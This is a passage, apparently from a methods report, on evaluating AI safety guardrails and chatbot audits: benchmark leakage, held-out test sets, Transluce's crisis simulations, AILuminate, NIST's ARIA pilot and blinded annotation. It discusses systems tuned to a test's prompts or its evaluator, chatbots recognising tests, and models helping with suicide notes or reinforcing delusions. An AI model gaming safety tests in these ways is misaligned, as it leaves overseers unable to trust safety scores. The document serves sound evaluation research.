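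Some of the new prompts may also test a policy that the guardrails were never meant to enforce. In a few, the user asks a shop to bend its returns rules, and in one, the user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse the returns requests, while the chemicals question calls for ordinary safety advice. A classifier trained on a general list of hazards could reasonably pass both. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out this mismatch, because they may be applying the same policy, one the classifier wasn't trained on.

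Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much classifiers' scores can differ between two tests when neither test uses prompts from the training data. The classifiers used a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts in a mix of malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual test, the classifier trained on part of each dataset and was scored on the rest. In the stricter test, Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and scored the classifier on it.

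The classifier's AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the classifier hadn't trained on any of that dataset, although the two scores came from somewhat different samples.

The gap may arise partly because classifiers learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source was enough to get the right answer. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. But the gap also appeared in datasets with both kinds of prompt, and disabling 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets barely changed the result. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the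 gap.

An unfamiliar topic can have a similar effect. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier called LEG on WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts. They then trained it again without any examples from four randomly chosen risk topics. The scores are F1 scores, although the text calls the copyright result accuracy:

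| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The fall for copyright is probably worse than it looks. If all the test prompts for that topic were unsafe, as the description suggests, precision was 100% and sensitivity fell from about 77% to 45%. The smallest counts consistent with those percentages are 24 and 14 violations caught out of 31. A classifier can learn from other topics many of the words used in violent requests, but a request to reproduce a song or a book may contain no alarming words.

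Even rewording a chatbot's reply can change a guard model's verdict on it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies and ran six open guard models on both versions. In one example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

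Among replies that a model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Among replies confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase rated unsafe. The high figures may come from very few replies, since the counts are missing and a rate such as 35.71% equals 5 out of 14. Still, a guardrail that rates paraphrases inconsistently could score lower on a reworded test whether or not it had trained on the original.

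Published prompts may be especially easy because their wording is explicit. *Intent Laundering* (2026) concludes that chatbots refuse prompts in two well-known safety collections largely because of their alarming wording. A classifier that relies on such wording will do well on many published tests without having seen them.

### Searching for the leak itself

None of this rules out leakage. Islam and Surdeanu found some when they checked their public datasets for overlap. About 10% of the test prompts in AEGIS2.0, another public collection, shared at least 90% of their distinct content words with a single training prompt in WildGuardMix. When they compared pairs of adjacent words instead, the figure was about 9%. In the other five pairings of training and test sets from different collections, it was at most 2.4%.

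A likely reason is that WildGuardMix merges several earlier collections. A developer could train on it and test on AEGIS2.0 as an outside dataset without noticing that a tenth of the test set overlaps with the training data.

Searching for paraphrases requires comparing meaning. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, used numerical representations of the texts to compare each test example with its nearest neighbour in the training data. For the task instructions only, at least 99.7% of test examples scored below 0.90 for similarity. The paper notes that similarity scores alone can't show whether an overlap affected performance.

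Outsiders usually can't run such a search, because they don't have the training data. Methods for inferring leakage from a model's behaviour are a poor substitute. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several of them on OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is known. None reliably identified which parts of a benchmark the model had trained on.

If a search finds copies, the tester can remove them and score the control again. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), which applies this method to brain scans, warns against reading an unchanged score as proof that the benchmark was sound. With prompts, for example, a classifier that has learned a collection's style may do equally well on the copied prompts and the rest. Scoring the control a third time, on an outside collection, can reveal this.

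### A design that separates the explanations

This problem is easiest to prepare for before publication. Test developers can split one pool of cases at random, as in the freeze-and-replace protocol, and publish only half. Any later difference between the halves then can't come from a change of author or style.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal questions in Thai, comes close to such a comparison. It has a public set and a held-out set built by the same method, and 13 models ranked almost identically on the two, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Later comparisons can use this result as a baseline. *GIM* (2026), a test of general reasoning, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private results across 47 model configurations.

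*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models' public scores ranged from 0.8 points below their private scores to 9.6 points above. If the public tasks happened to be easier, every model would score higher on them, so the differences between developers are more informative than the average gap. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, and open-source models averaged 3.8 points higher. *MCP-Atlas* compared only a few models from each developer, so it treats this difference as a reason to look further, not as proof of memorisation. None of these tests measures safety, but their gaps are far smaller than Qwen3Guard's.

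Most safety collections were published in full, so a tester has to write the unseen prompts afterwards. The new prompts should follow the original writing instructions and match the old ones in topic, difficulty and share of violations. For example, in a published case the companion bot might belittle a user's old friends before a Saturday outing. In a matched new case, it might belittle the user's choir before a rehearsal, just as openly. Both sets also need the same proportion of harmless conversations about such plans.

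Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, closely matched the wording of harmful and harmless requests. They took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each one as an ordinary person might type it, then write a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. For instance, a question about printing banknotes becomes harmless when the notes are stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, so that later pairs could use those words in the other kind.

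In many public collections, the words alone were enough to predict the answer. On some, simple classifiers scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. Wu and Wei built their pairs to study how classifiers improve with more data, and didn't use them to compare old and new prompts for signs of leakage.

A model that trained on the original request may recognise a close rewrite, so a small fall in the score doesn't rule out leakage. Entirely new cases avoid this problem but are harder to match to the originals in difficulty. A tester can use both. If the score doesn't fall much on either, recognition of the old prompts becomes a much less likely explanation for the original result.

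Even careful matching can fail, as it did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet and got slightly harder pictures. The remedy is to include controls trained before the old set was published. They can't have learned from its publication, so any gap they show measures the difference between the sets. In this invented example, all the controls have the same false-alarm rate:

| Controls trained | Violations caught, published set | Violations caught, new set | Gap |
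|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before publication | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| After publication | 88% | 74% | 14 points |

The older controls' 6-point gap suggests that the new prompts are harder. Publication might explain the other 8 points. Its effect may be larger than that, because better models can lose fewer points on a harder test, as Recht and colleagues found for images. If the older controls had also shown a 14-point gap, there would be no sign of leakage.

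This comparison needs many prompts. With 500 violations in each set and one control in each row, the 95% interval for the extra 8 points would run from roughly 0 to 16 if the errors were independent. The 135 new violations in the guardrail comparison would be too few to detect an effect of this size. Testing several controls of each age would help show whether the pattern depends on one unusual model.

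Publication and training dates can also mislead. A guardrail classifier is often fine-tuned from an older language model, so the tester needs the training dates of both. Many prompts circulated before anyone collected them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a model's developer may get private access to material before its public release, and that test cases are no longer new to later models once they are public.

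A steady score across a training cutoff does not prove that nothing leaked. *Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent fall in scores after models' cutoff dates on mathematics and physics questions written by language models. This could mean that exposure to the source material didn't help, or that rewriting the material as new questions hid the advantage.

If the extra gap is real, it could come from copied prompts in the training data or from developers who read the published set and wrote training examples in its style. To tell these apart, the developer would have to remove the copies, retrain the control and run both versions on the published and new prompts. If the gap remained, copying would be an unlikely explanation, and the developer could then look at how its team had used the published prompts.

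## Outside tests of deployed chatbots

Outsiders can write their own cases, keep them from the developers and test the product that people use. They can also look for harms the developers didn't think of. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, list two related criticisms of in-house testing: that companies don't blind it well enough, and that it favours the developers' categories of harm over those users might name. However, outsiders usually can't retrain a control to find out why it scored well.

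The drawback of outside testing is that the tester usually can't switch the control off. The developer of the companion bot can compare replies with and without the supervisor, but an outside tester sees only the combined effect of the model, its instructions, any filters and the app's own messages. When a reply is bad, the tester can't tell from it which part failed.

### Transluce's simulated users in crisis

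In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of how chatbots respond to people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce created 157 simulated users, many of them designed to be difficult, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 variants of AI systems from eight developers. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts.

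According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in simulated conversations. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped write farewell notes, or fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) also reports that replies increasingly combine help and harm, for example when a model urges the user to seek support but also writes the requested text. A judge that only checked for a hotline number would pass that reply.

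Seven of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven, including help with suicide-related fiction, during the evaluation. Identifying behaviours this way is good for finding new faults, but it may favour those on which the tested models happen to do badly. Testing with new simulated users would give a fairer estimate of how common those seven are.

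The number of conversations also makes the test look more precise than it is. Each variant had about 650 conversations on average, but with only 157 different simulated users. If a model never failed with any of them, the rule of three would still put the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at nearly 2% of similar users. The limit is higher for suicide alone, since some of the simulated users had other problems.

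Transluce checked its simulated users and judges with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use. Human labels can show whether a judge marks the right replies, and data about real use can show whether simulated users write like real ones. Even with these checks, the 2% to 36% range doesn't estimate the rate among the public, because Transluce chose so many difficult cases. The choice of simulator can also greatly affect the results. In the CompanionSafe pilot, the unsafe rate more than tripled when a different model played the user.

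### Apps and programming interfaces

Most outside tests use a model's API, the programming interface for other software. Consumers use an app, which may add instructions, filters and messages. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare models in the API and the apps. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners pointing to sources of help.

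Other audits have found larger differences. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app was safer than its API, and that Meta AI blocked harmful requests before the model could respond. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic differences in moderation between APIs and web interfaces.

These results may be compatible. The Centre made adversarial attempts to obtain harmful content, and a filter can easily catch a blunt request. Transluce's users were in distress, and much of the remaining harm came from ordinary-looking tasks that such a filter would probably miss. A companion bot's isolating replies are closer to this second kind of harm, so a good result on blunt requests would be weak evidence about such replies.

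Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because developers no longer offer them in their apps. The improvement it found since GPT-4o is therefore for models accessed through the API, and may differ from the change users experienced in the apps.

### What the developers supplied and what they could see

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies therefore knew something about the material behind the test, but patterns are much less useful than test cases to someone writing rules. The simulated users may also resemble ChatGPT and Claude users more than companion app users.

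Transluce published a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a disclosure under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that covers independence, access and transparency. Anyone relying on the results should check these documents to find out who could see the simulated users or the findings before publication, and who could ask for changes.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, uses such terms. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. They can't use this early access to change the score, but it gives them time to patch the reported failures before the public reads about them.

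Transluce released the transcripts, judgements, simulated users and scoring guides with its results. Outsiders can now check its work, but developers can also train models on all of this material. For models built after August 2026, the 157 simulated users are best treated as a development set. Transluce also plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Other testers could use them to create new simulated users, though developers will be able to practise on users made with the same tools.

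### Practice prompts and secret prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety test for general-purpose chatbots, is run by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, which publishes one set of prompts for practice and keeps another secret for the official score. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Each prompt is a single message, so the test can't detect a companion bot gradually drawing a user away from friends.

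As of late 2025, MLCommons listed version 1.0 of the safety test in English, French and Chinese, with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts in each language. There are four forms of the test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes as follows:

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Results publishable |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
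| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

Anyone can use the demo prompts. Developers can request the full practice set, run the offline test as often as they like while adjusting a system, and then use the online test to prepare for the official one. MLCommons administers the official test and lets developers publish the result under its name.

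A much better score on the practice prompts than on the official ones suggests that a chatbot was tuned to the practice prompts. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them into the two sets. If the split was random, the sets should be about equally hard. Assuming independent prompts, the two scores of a chatbot that breaks the rules on 5% of prompts should be within about 0.6 points of each other 95% of the time. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts in each set, the margin is about 2 points.

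The fair comparison is between the online practice test and the official test, because they use the same evaluator. A gap between the offline and official scores could mean that the open-source evaluator is more lenient.

A small gap is much weaker evidence that no tuning took place. The same suppliers wrote both sets, so a developer who trains a chatbot on their style may raise both scores equally. Developers can also learn what the private evaluator tends to accept. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that none of the tested models had access to the evaluator when AILuminate launched, but developers can now use the online practice test to have it score replies before the official run. A chatbot tuned to what this evaluator accepts would do well on both sets without being equally safe by human standards.

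MLCommons' technical page describes the demo prompts as a random 10% of the official test, but its release announcement describes them as 10% of the practice set. The second account is more plausible, because the demo prompts are public and the official ones are confidential.

The rules for renewing the secret set are also unclear. MLCommons calls its prompts "regularly updated" but doesn't say on the technical page how often it replaces official prompts, or how many, so readers can't tell how many earlier systems were already tested on the prompts behind a new score.

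### People testing assigned limits in NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used human testers as well as scripts. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals that fit a user's diet, and plan trips without making up facts. These limits stand in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information.

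NIST (2025) counted an application as violating its limits if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. Red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) could succeed by getting the TV bot to refuse a harmless question about an actor's other shows. This definition covers controls that block too much, but the published violation counts combine the two kinds of failure, so readers can't use them to calculate sensitivity and false alarms separately.

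The developers tuned their applications to the specified scenarios, so the pilot tested new conversations under known rules. It had three parts: a fixed script supplied 16 prompts across the three tasks, red teamers attacked the applications, and ordinary users tried to get something useful from them. Kennedy and colleagues report that a related public exercise enrolled 457 people as red teamers. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) analyze responses from 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users.

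Annotators' scores for violations, where 10 is the highest risk, were:

| | Application A, travel | Application B, TV | Application C, meals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scripted prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red teamers | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Ordinary users | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Each column covers a different application doing a different task, so only scores within a column are comparable. Even those comparisons are rough, because the samples were small and the scores come without margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues avoided ranking the applications for this reason.

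The meal planner's violation score was more than twice as high on the script as with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its broader reliability scores were also worse on the script, possibly because users overlooked problems, the application handled automated prompts badly, or the script didn't resemble normal use. The first explanation doesn't fit the violation scores in the table, since annotators judged both kinds of conversation.

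Users can miss violations, so relying on their complaints alone would leave some undetected. When ordinary users of the TV application were asked whether it had revealed spoilers, their summary score was 0, the lowest possible risk. Annotators who read such conversations gave 3.26. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not realise that a reply has given away the plot, and a lonely user may not notice that a companion bot is discouraging other friendships.

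The labels were also uncertain. Annotators found a violation in 185 of 630 clear yes-or-no judgements (29%) before calibration and in 49 of 267 (18%) after it. The two sets of judgements may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. Both sets include deliberate attacks, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often the applications fail in everyday use. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for similar evaluations.

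### Donated companion conversations

Using real conversations avoids the question of whether simulated users are realistic, but it raises other questions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit that began with 553 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. It excluded roleplay unrelated to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful, which left 145 transcripts.

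The filter removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts (398 of 496) but only 18% of those from Replika (10 of 57). Filtering was reasonable for a study of how companions respond to users' real troubles, but it left the audit with little evidence about roleplay, where a companion may be just as possessive.

The donors chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most embarrassing ones. The transcripts also don't include each character's settings. If a Character.AI companion sulks when the user plans to see a friend, an auditor can't tell whether the user had asked for a jealous character. The answer could change the correct label, because an operator might forbid such behaviour by default but allow it in a story the user set up.

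Chu and colleagues classified each user message and each reply, then estimated how each system tended to respond to vulnerable users. Replika mostly asked questions and offered warmth, while Character.AI had no dominant style. GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, but its conversations came from a separate study in which 110 participants chatted with it weekly for four weeks. Chu and colleagues therefore treat the contrasts as differences between datasets and settings, not simply between products.

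A language model labelled the replies and often missed those in which the chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere. Measured against the labels of two human annotators, it found only 29% to 34% of these, although 85% to 92% of those it marked were right. If these rates hold for the whole collection, such replies were about two and a half to three times as common as the labels indicate. An operator relying on the labels alone would underestimate how often the companions resisted their users and conclude that they almost never did.

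Simulation gives the tester more control, because real users cannot all be put in the same situation. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) generated 2,240 conversations covering 16 chatbot behaviours in seven kinds of use. It used the same opening messages for every behaviour, so differences in how people rated the behaviours could not be due to different openings. But Anthis and colleagues caution that simulated conversations may not match the mix found in real use, and most of the prompts they tried failed to make the simulator use words like "dear" and "honey" at a natural rate.

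Simulation also protects privacy. A user can consent to donating a conversation, but the sister or former partner they discuss usually can't. Removing names may not hide who these people are, and removing every personal detail may destroy the context annotators need. Transluce's use of anonymised patterns is a good compromise, although outsiders then depend on the companies to describe their users accurately. For the companion bot, donated conversations would be most useful for discovering new forms of isolating talk and checking the simulated users. Simulated pairs would be better for comparing two versions of the control.

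### How a secret set wears out

Running a secret test can reveal its prompts to the developer of the system being tested. The official AILuminate test requires the system to be available through an API or a hosting service, so every prompt passes through a server that the evaluator doesn't run. If the developer runs that server and keeps logs, it may have the whole set of prompts after one test. The logs don't include the evaluator's verdicts, but the developer can label the replies itself.

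Contracts can forbid this use of the logs, and technical checks can help enforce them. SecureBio bars companies from training on its tests. It also adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. It regularly compares models' scores on its shared tasks with their scores on tasks it keeps private. Companies receive only summary scores, which makes it harder for them to identify individual tasks and fix a model's performance on them. Developers can still learn from summary scores if they submit enough versions of a model, as with the contest rankings described earlier.

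Developers learn more from published failures than from scores. Transluce's results show that models still help with farewell notes, so a developer could train a chatbot to refuse every such request. That may protect some users, but the chatbot might still miss the same distress behind another request, such as help finding a new home for a pet. Reusing a test format may also help a system recognise a test.

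The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, in a piece summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute, argues for being open about purpose and method but withholding sensitive data, partly to avoid contaminating tests. An outside tester can take its published examples only from prompts it is about to retire, much as a team might publish its used test sets. If a failure is too serious to wait, the tester should report it immediately and retire every prompt that tests the same thing in a similar way.

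A tester who replaces only part of the secret set each time can compare a chatbot's scores on old and new prompts in the same run. If the chatbot does worse on the new prompts, the tester can run an older model on both groups, as with published prompts, to check whether the new ones are simply harder.

The tester has to be able to run the older model from a saved copy, as with a model that has downloadable weights. Deployed apps change without notice and companies withdraw old versions, so the tester may be unable to rerun last year's product when the new prompts are ready.

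## What changes when raters or systems know too much

Even when test prompts are kept secret from developers, the people who label the replies can bias a result, as can a chatbot that recognises the test. An annotator who knows a reply came from the version with the new supervisor may judge an ambiguous sentence more leniently. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where blinded and unblinded assessors have rated the same patients.

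### Two assessments of the same patients

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not. Both groups judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Both groups assessed nearly all the patients, so differences between the patients can't explain a gap between the two results.

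For each trial, the researchers calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure twice, once from blinded assessments and once from unblinded ones, and divided the unblinded figure by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, but in 15 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessments were more favourable to the treatment.

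Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards everyone, but especially towards treated patients. In the treated groups they recorded 421 failures, 35% fewer than the 649 that blinded assessors recorded. In the control groups they recorded 563 rather than 686, or 18% fewer. Equal leniency towards both groups would have distorted the comparison much less.

A few changed judgements were enough to produce this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between their results. Most disagreements cancel out, so the bias comes from a small surplus in one direction.

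In the earlier invented comparison of 200 difficult conversations, the chatbot committed 40 violations with the control off and 26 with it on. If those counts came from blinded annotators, unblinded annotators with the average bias found in the clinical trials who also counted 40 violations with the control off would count only 17 or 18 with it on. The improvement would grow from 7 percentage points to about 11 because eight or nine of the 400 labels changed. A random recheck of 50 labels would find about one of them on average.

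Subjective medical outcomes are the closest match to boundary judgements because both require interpretation. A rater has to decide whether a patient's angina has become less severe, or whether "I'll be lonely on Saturday" is affection or pressure. The average ratio was 0.55 in trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 in trials with moderately subjective ones. This is the expected pattern, but the difference could be due to chance, and the review included no clearly objective outcomes such as death. Scoring a test that only searches replies for banned words takes little interpretation, so blinding the scorer would probably make little difference.

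The review also found no clear link between the size of the bias and how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial, though with 21 trials it could easily have missed a link. Still, the result is a reason not to treat independence as a substitute for blinding. SHIELD's single annotator was one of its senior authors, but an outsider would have needed blinding too.

Unblinded assessors also exaggerate benefits on rating scales, which are closer to scoring a reply from 1 to 5. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) puts the exaggeration at 0.23 standard deviations.

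### Smaller effects in comparisons between trials

A later study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), compared whole trials with one another and found no evidence of an average difference between those with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors. For trials not reported as double blind, the ratio was 1.02 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.13) across 74 meta-analyses. The study concluded that blinding may matter less than people often believe, or that imprecision and other differences between the trials may have hidden the effect of blinding. It recommended that trials continue to use blinding.

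These results are compatible with those of Hróbjartsson and colleagues. Unblinded trials may also differ from blinded ones in their patients, treatments and general quality, and any of these differences could mask a bias. Averaging over all kinds of outcome also dilutes the bias, because someone recording an objective outcome such as a death has little room for leniency. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports a ratio of 1.01 for unblinded assessors when studies pooled objective and subjective outcomes.

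*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. For conversation tests, the comparisons within trials deserve more weight because they isolate the effect of what the assessor knew and mostly concern matters of judgement. They don't give testers a figure for correcting an unblinded result. Even in the 2012 review, the interval for the exaggeration runs from 4% to 57%, and none of the assessors were labelling chatbot replies.

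### What to hide from annotators

Two recent tests of AI agents, which take actions on a phone or computer, illustrate blinded labelling. Although these are not chatbot tests, their annotators also read a record of what a system did and chose a label for it.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real phone use. In one, a user has asked for a song and the phone shows a page requiring a paid subscription. The agent's next action can be safe (asking the user before paying), unsafe (subscribing) or neither (tapping somewhere irrelevant). To check the labelling, two experts independently judged a sample of actions by eight models. They saw the user's instruction, the recent history, the screenshot, the safety rules and the action, but not the model's name, the reference label, the automatic score or the other expert's judgement.

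The experts gave the same label to 86.1% of 158 representative actions (κ = 0.781, where κ is agreement corrected for chance) and to 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (κ = 0.748). A third expert settled disputes only after the researchers calculated these figures. Hiding the model's name guards against favouritism, and hiding the labels and scores keeps an expert from going along with an existing answer.

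In the same work, reviewers building the collection checked earlier labels with those labels in view. This catches slips quickly, but a reviewer who sees "safe" already filled in needs a reason to change it. Tang and colleagues describe this step as quality control and don't count it as independent verification.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used blinding to check an LLM judge. The test gives agents long tasks with simulated tools, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, decides whether each agent stayed safe throughout. Two people labelled 216 of the resulting records without seeing the judge's verdicts or explanations. The sample covered nine kinds of risk and three agents, and the researchers chose it without regard to the verdicts, so they couldn't have favoured records on which the judge did well.

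The two annotators agreed on 210 records, and the judge matched them on 202 of those, or 96.2%. Chen and colleagues excluded the six on which the annotators disagreed. Excluding such records can inflate a judge's score, because they are usually difficult and the judge is more likely to get them wrong. Here the effect is small. The judge's accuracy on the full sample would be 93.5% if it was wrong on all six and 96.3% if it was right on all six.

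Conversation tests can easily have more disputes. Suppose annotators disagree on 40 of 200 companion conversations, and the judge matches them on 152 of the other 160. The published accuracy would be 95%. If adjudicators then settled the 40 disputed conversations and the judge matched 24 of their decisions, its accuracy on all 200 would be 88%.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reported the disputed cases instead of leaving them out. They studied how AI agents leak private information when they pass summaries to one another. Two outside annotators checked 130 outputs from which software had already removed the forbidden phrases. The annotators agreed that 10 outputs contained a leak and disagreed about 27. Wang and colleagues reported the 10 (7.7%) as a minimum and the 27 as unresolved. Counting all the disputed outputs as leaks would raise the rate to 28%. That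 range is more useful to an operator than a single percentage calculated only from the outputs on which the annotators agreed.

Adjudication can undo blinding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a blinded committee reviewed the judgements of unblinded clinicians, partly because such committees often know the earlier judgement and may review only the events the clinicians reported. A test of the companion control would have the same problem if only the control's alarms were sent for a second opinion. Adjudicators might reclassify some apparent false alarms as correct, but they would never see the conversations in which both the control and the first annotator had missed a violation.

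Analysts can also be blinded. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how subjective each trial's outcome was, the raters worked from copies of the trial reports with the comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out. Similarly, a chatbot tester can remove the control's verdicts from the file before deciding which conversations to exclude.

### Interventions that reveal the version

A drug trial can often give both groups identical pills, but a safety control changes the text that annotators read, which can reveal the condition they are rating. SHIELD's interface shows a warning after an alarm, and the filtered chatbots of Xu and colleagues changed the subject with a stock sentence. A supervisor that rewrites replies might leave them shorter or more formal than the rest of the conversation. Similar problems occur in medicine, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in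 which supposedly blinded assessors had clearly learned the treatment, for example because X-rays showed ceramic material from the experimental procedure.

A visible warning can bias labels in more than one way. One annotator may give the system credit for noticing a problem and overlook a possessive sentence beside the warning. Another may take the warning as evidence of harm and label an acceptable reply as a violation. The tester would then count a false alarm as a correct warning, which raises the control's measured predictive value.

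The most effective remedy is to have annotators label the chatbot's original reply before the control acts on it, as in the freeze-and-replace protocol. The annotators then have no intervention to recognise, and the tester needs only their labels to calculate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

This is impossible when the safe behaviour is trained into the chatbot, and it is harder in long conversations. If the supervisor displays a warning in the fifth round, that warning is part of the history for every later reply. The tester can stop scoring detection at the first intervention, but will then learn nothing about later rounds. Deleting the warning from the history is worse, because the user's next message may be a response to it.

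Labels on original replies also can't show whether an intervention helped. That needs a separate judgement of what the user finally saw. The three outcomes that Tang and colleagues used for phone agents are a good model for this judgement. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases but took the safe one in only 19.0%, so most of the time it did nothing relevant. A companion control that replaces every possessive reply with "Let's talk about something else" would likewise prevent the violation but fail to help a lonely user who is wondering whether to go out.

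The quality of the interventions should be rated by people who haven't read the original replies, because anyone who has read them knows what the control changed. Even these raters usually can't be fully blinded, because they have to read the intervention to rate it. The report should therefore give intervention quality separately from the detection results, so that a doubtful rating of one doesn't affect the other.

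### Mixed order, decoys and guesses

When annotators have to read the final replies, the tester can still make the version harder to identify. Mixing the versions in random order prevents a tired or increasingly strict annotator from treating one version differently just because it came last, but it doesn't hide a stock sentence that reveals the version. It's also better to give the two versions of a conversation to different annotators, because someone who reads both will compare them and may work out which is which.

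Decoys can help with that. The tester adds warnings to some conversations in which the control raised no alarm, and adds stock changes of subject to some conversations from the unprotected chatbot, so a warning no longer proves that the control was on. The tester leaves the decoys out of the results. Decoys add to the labelling work. They also have to be believable, because annotators who saw a safety warning after "Sleep well, talk tomorrow" would realise that some of the warnings are fake.

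Check items, whose correct labels are already known, show whether annotators are paying attention. Wang and colleagues included six, and both annotators labeled all six correctly. These items need to be excluded from the results. The researchers left them out when calculating the leak rate, but the 80.1% agreement they report matches 109 of 136 outputs, a total that would include the six. Without them, agreement would be 79.2%.

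The tester can check how well the blinding worked by asking annotators to guess which version they are rating. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a systematic review, describes a pilot trial in which assessors guessed participants' groups. Their guesses were associated with the actual groups, possibly because participants made remarks that gave their group away. A companion bot's user can likewise reveal the version by complaining about "that pop-up again".

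If each version supplies half the conversations, annotators who guess the version at random would be right about half the time. For 200 independent guesses, 95% of results would fall between 43% and 57%. The tester should ask for guesses only after the annotators have submitted all their labels, because asking encourages them to look for clues.

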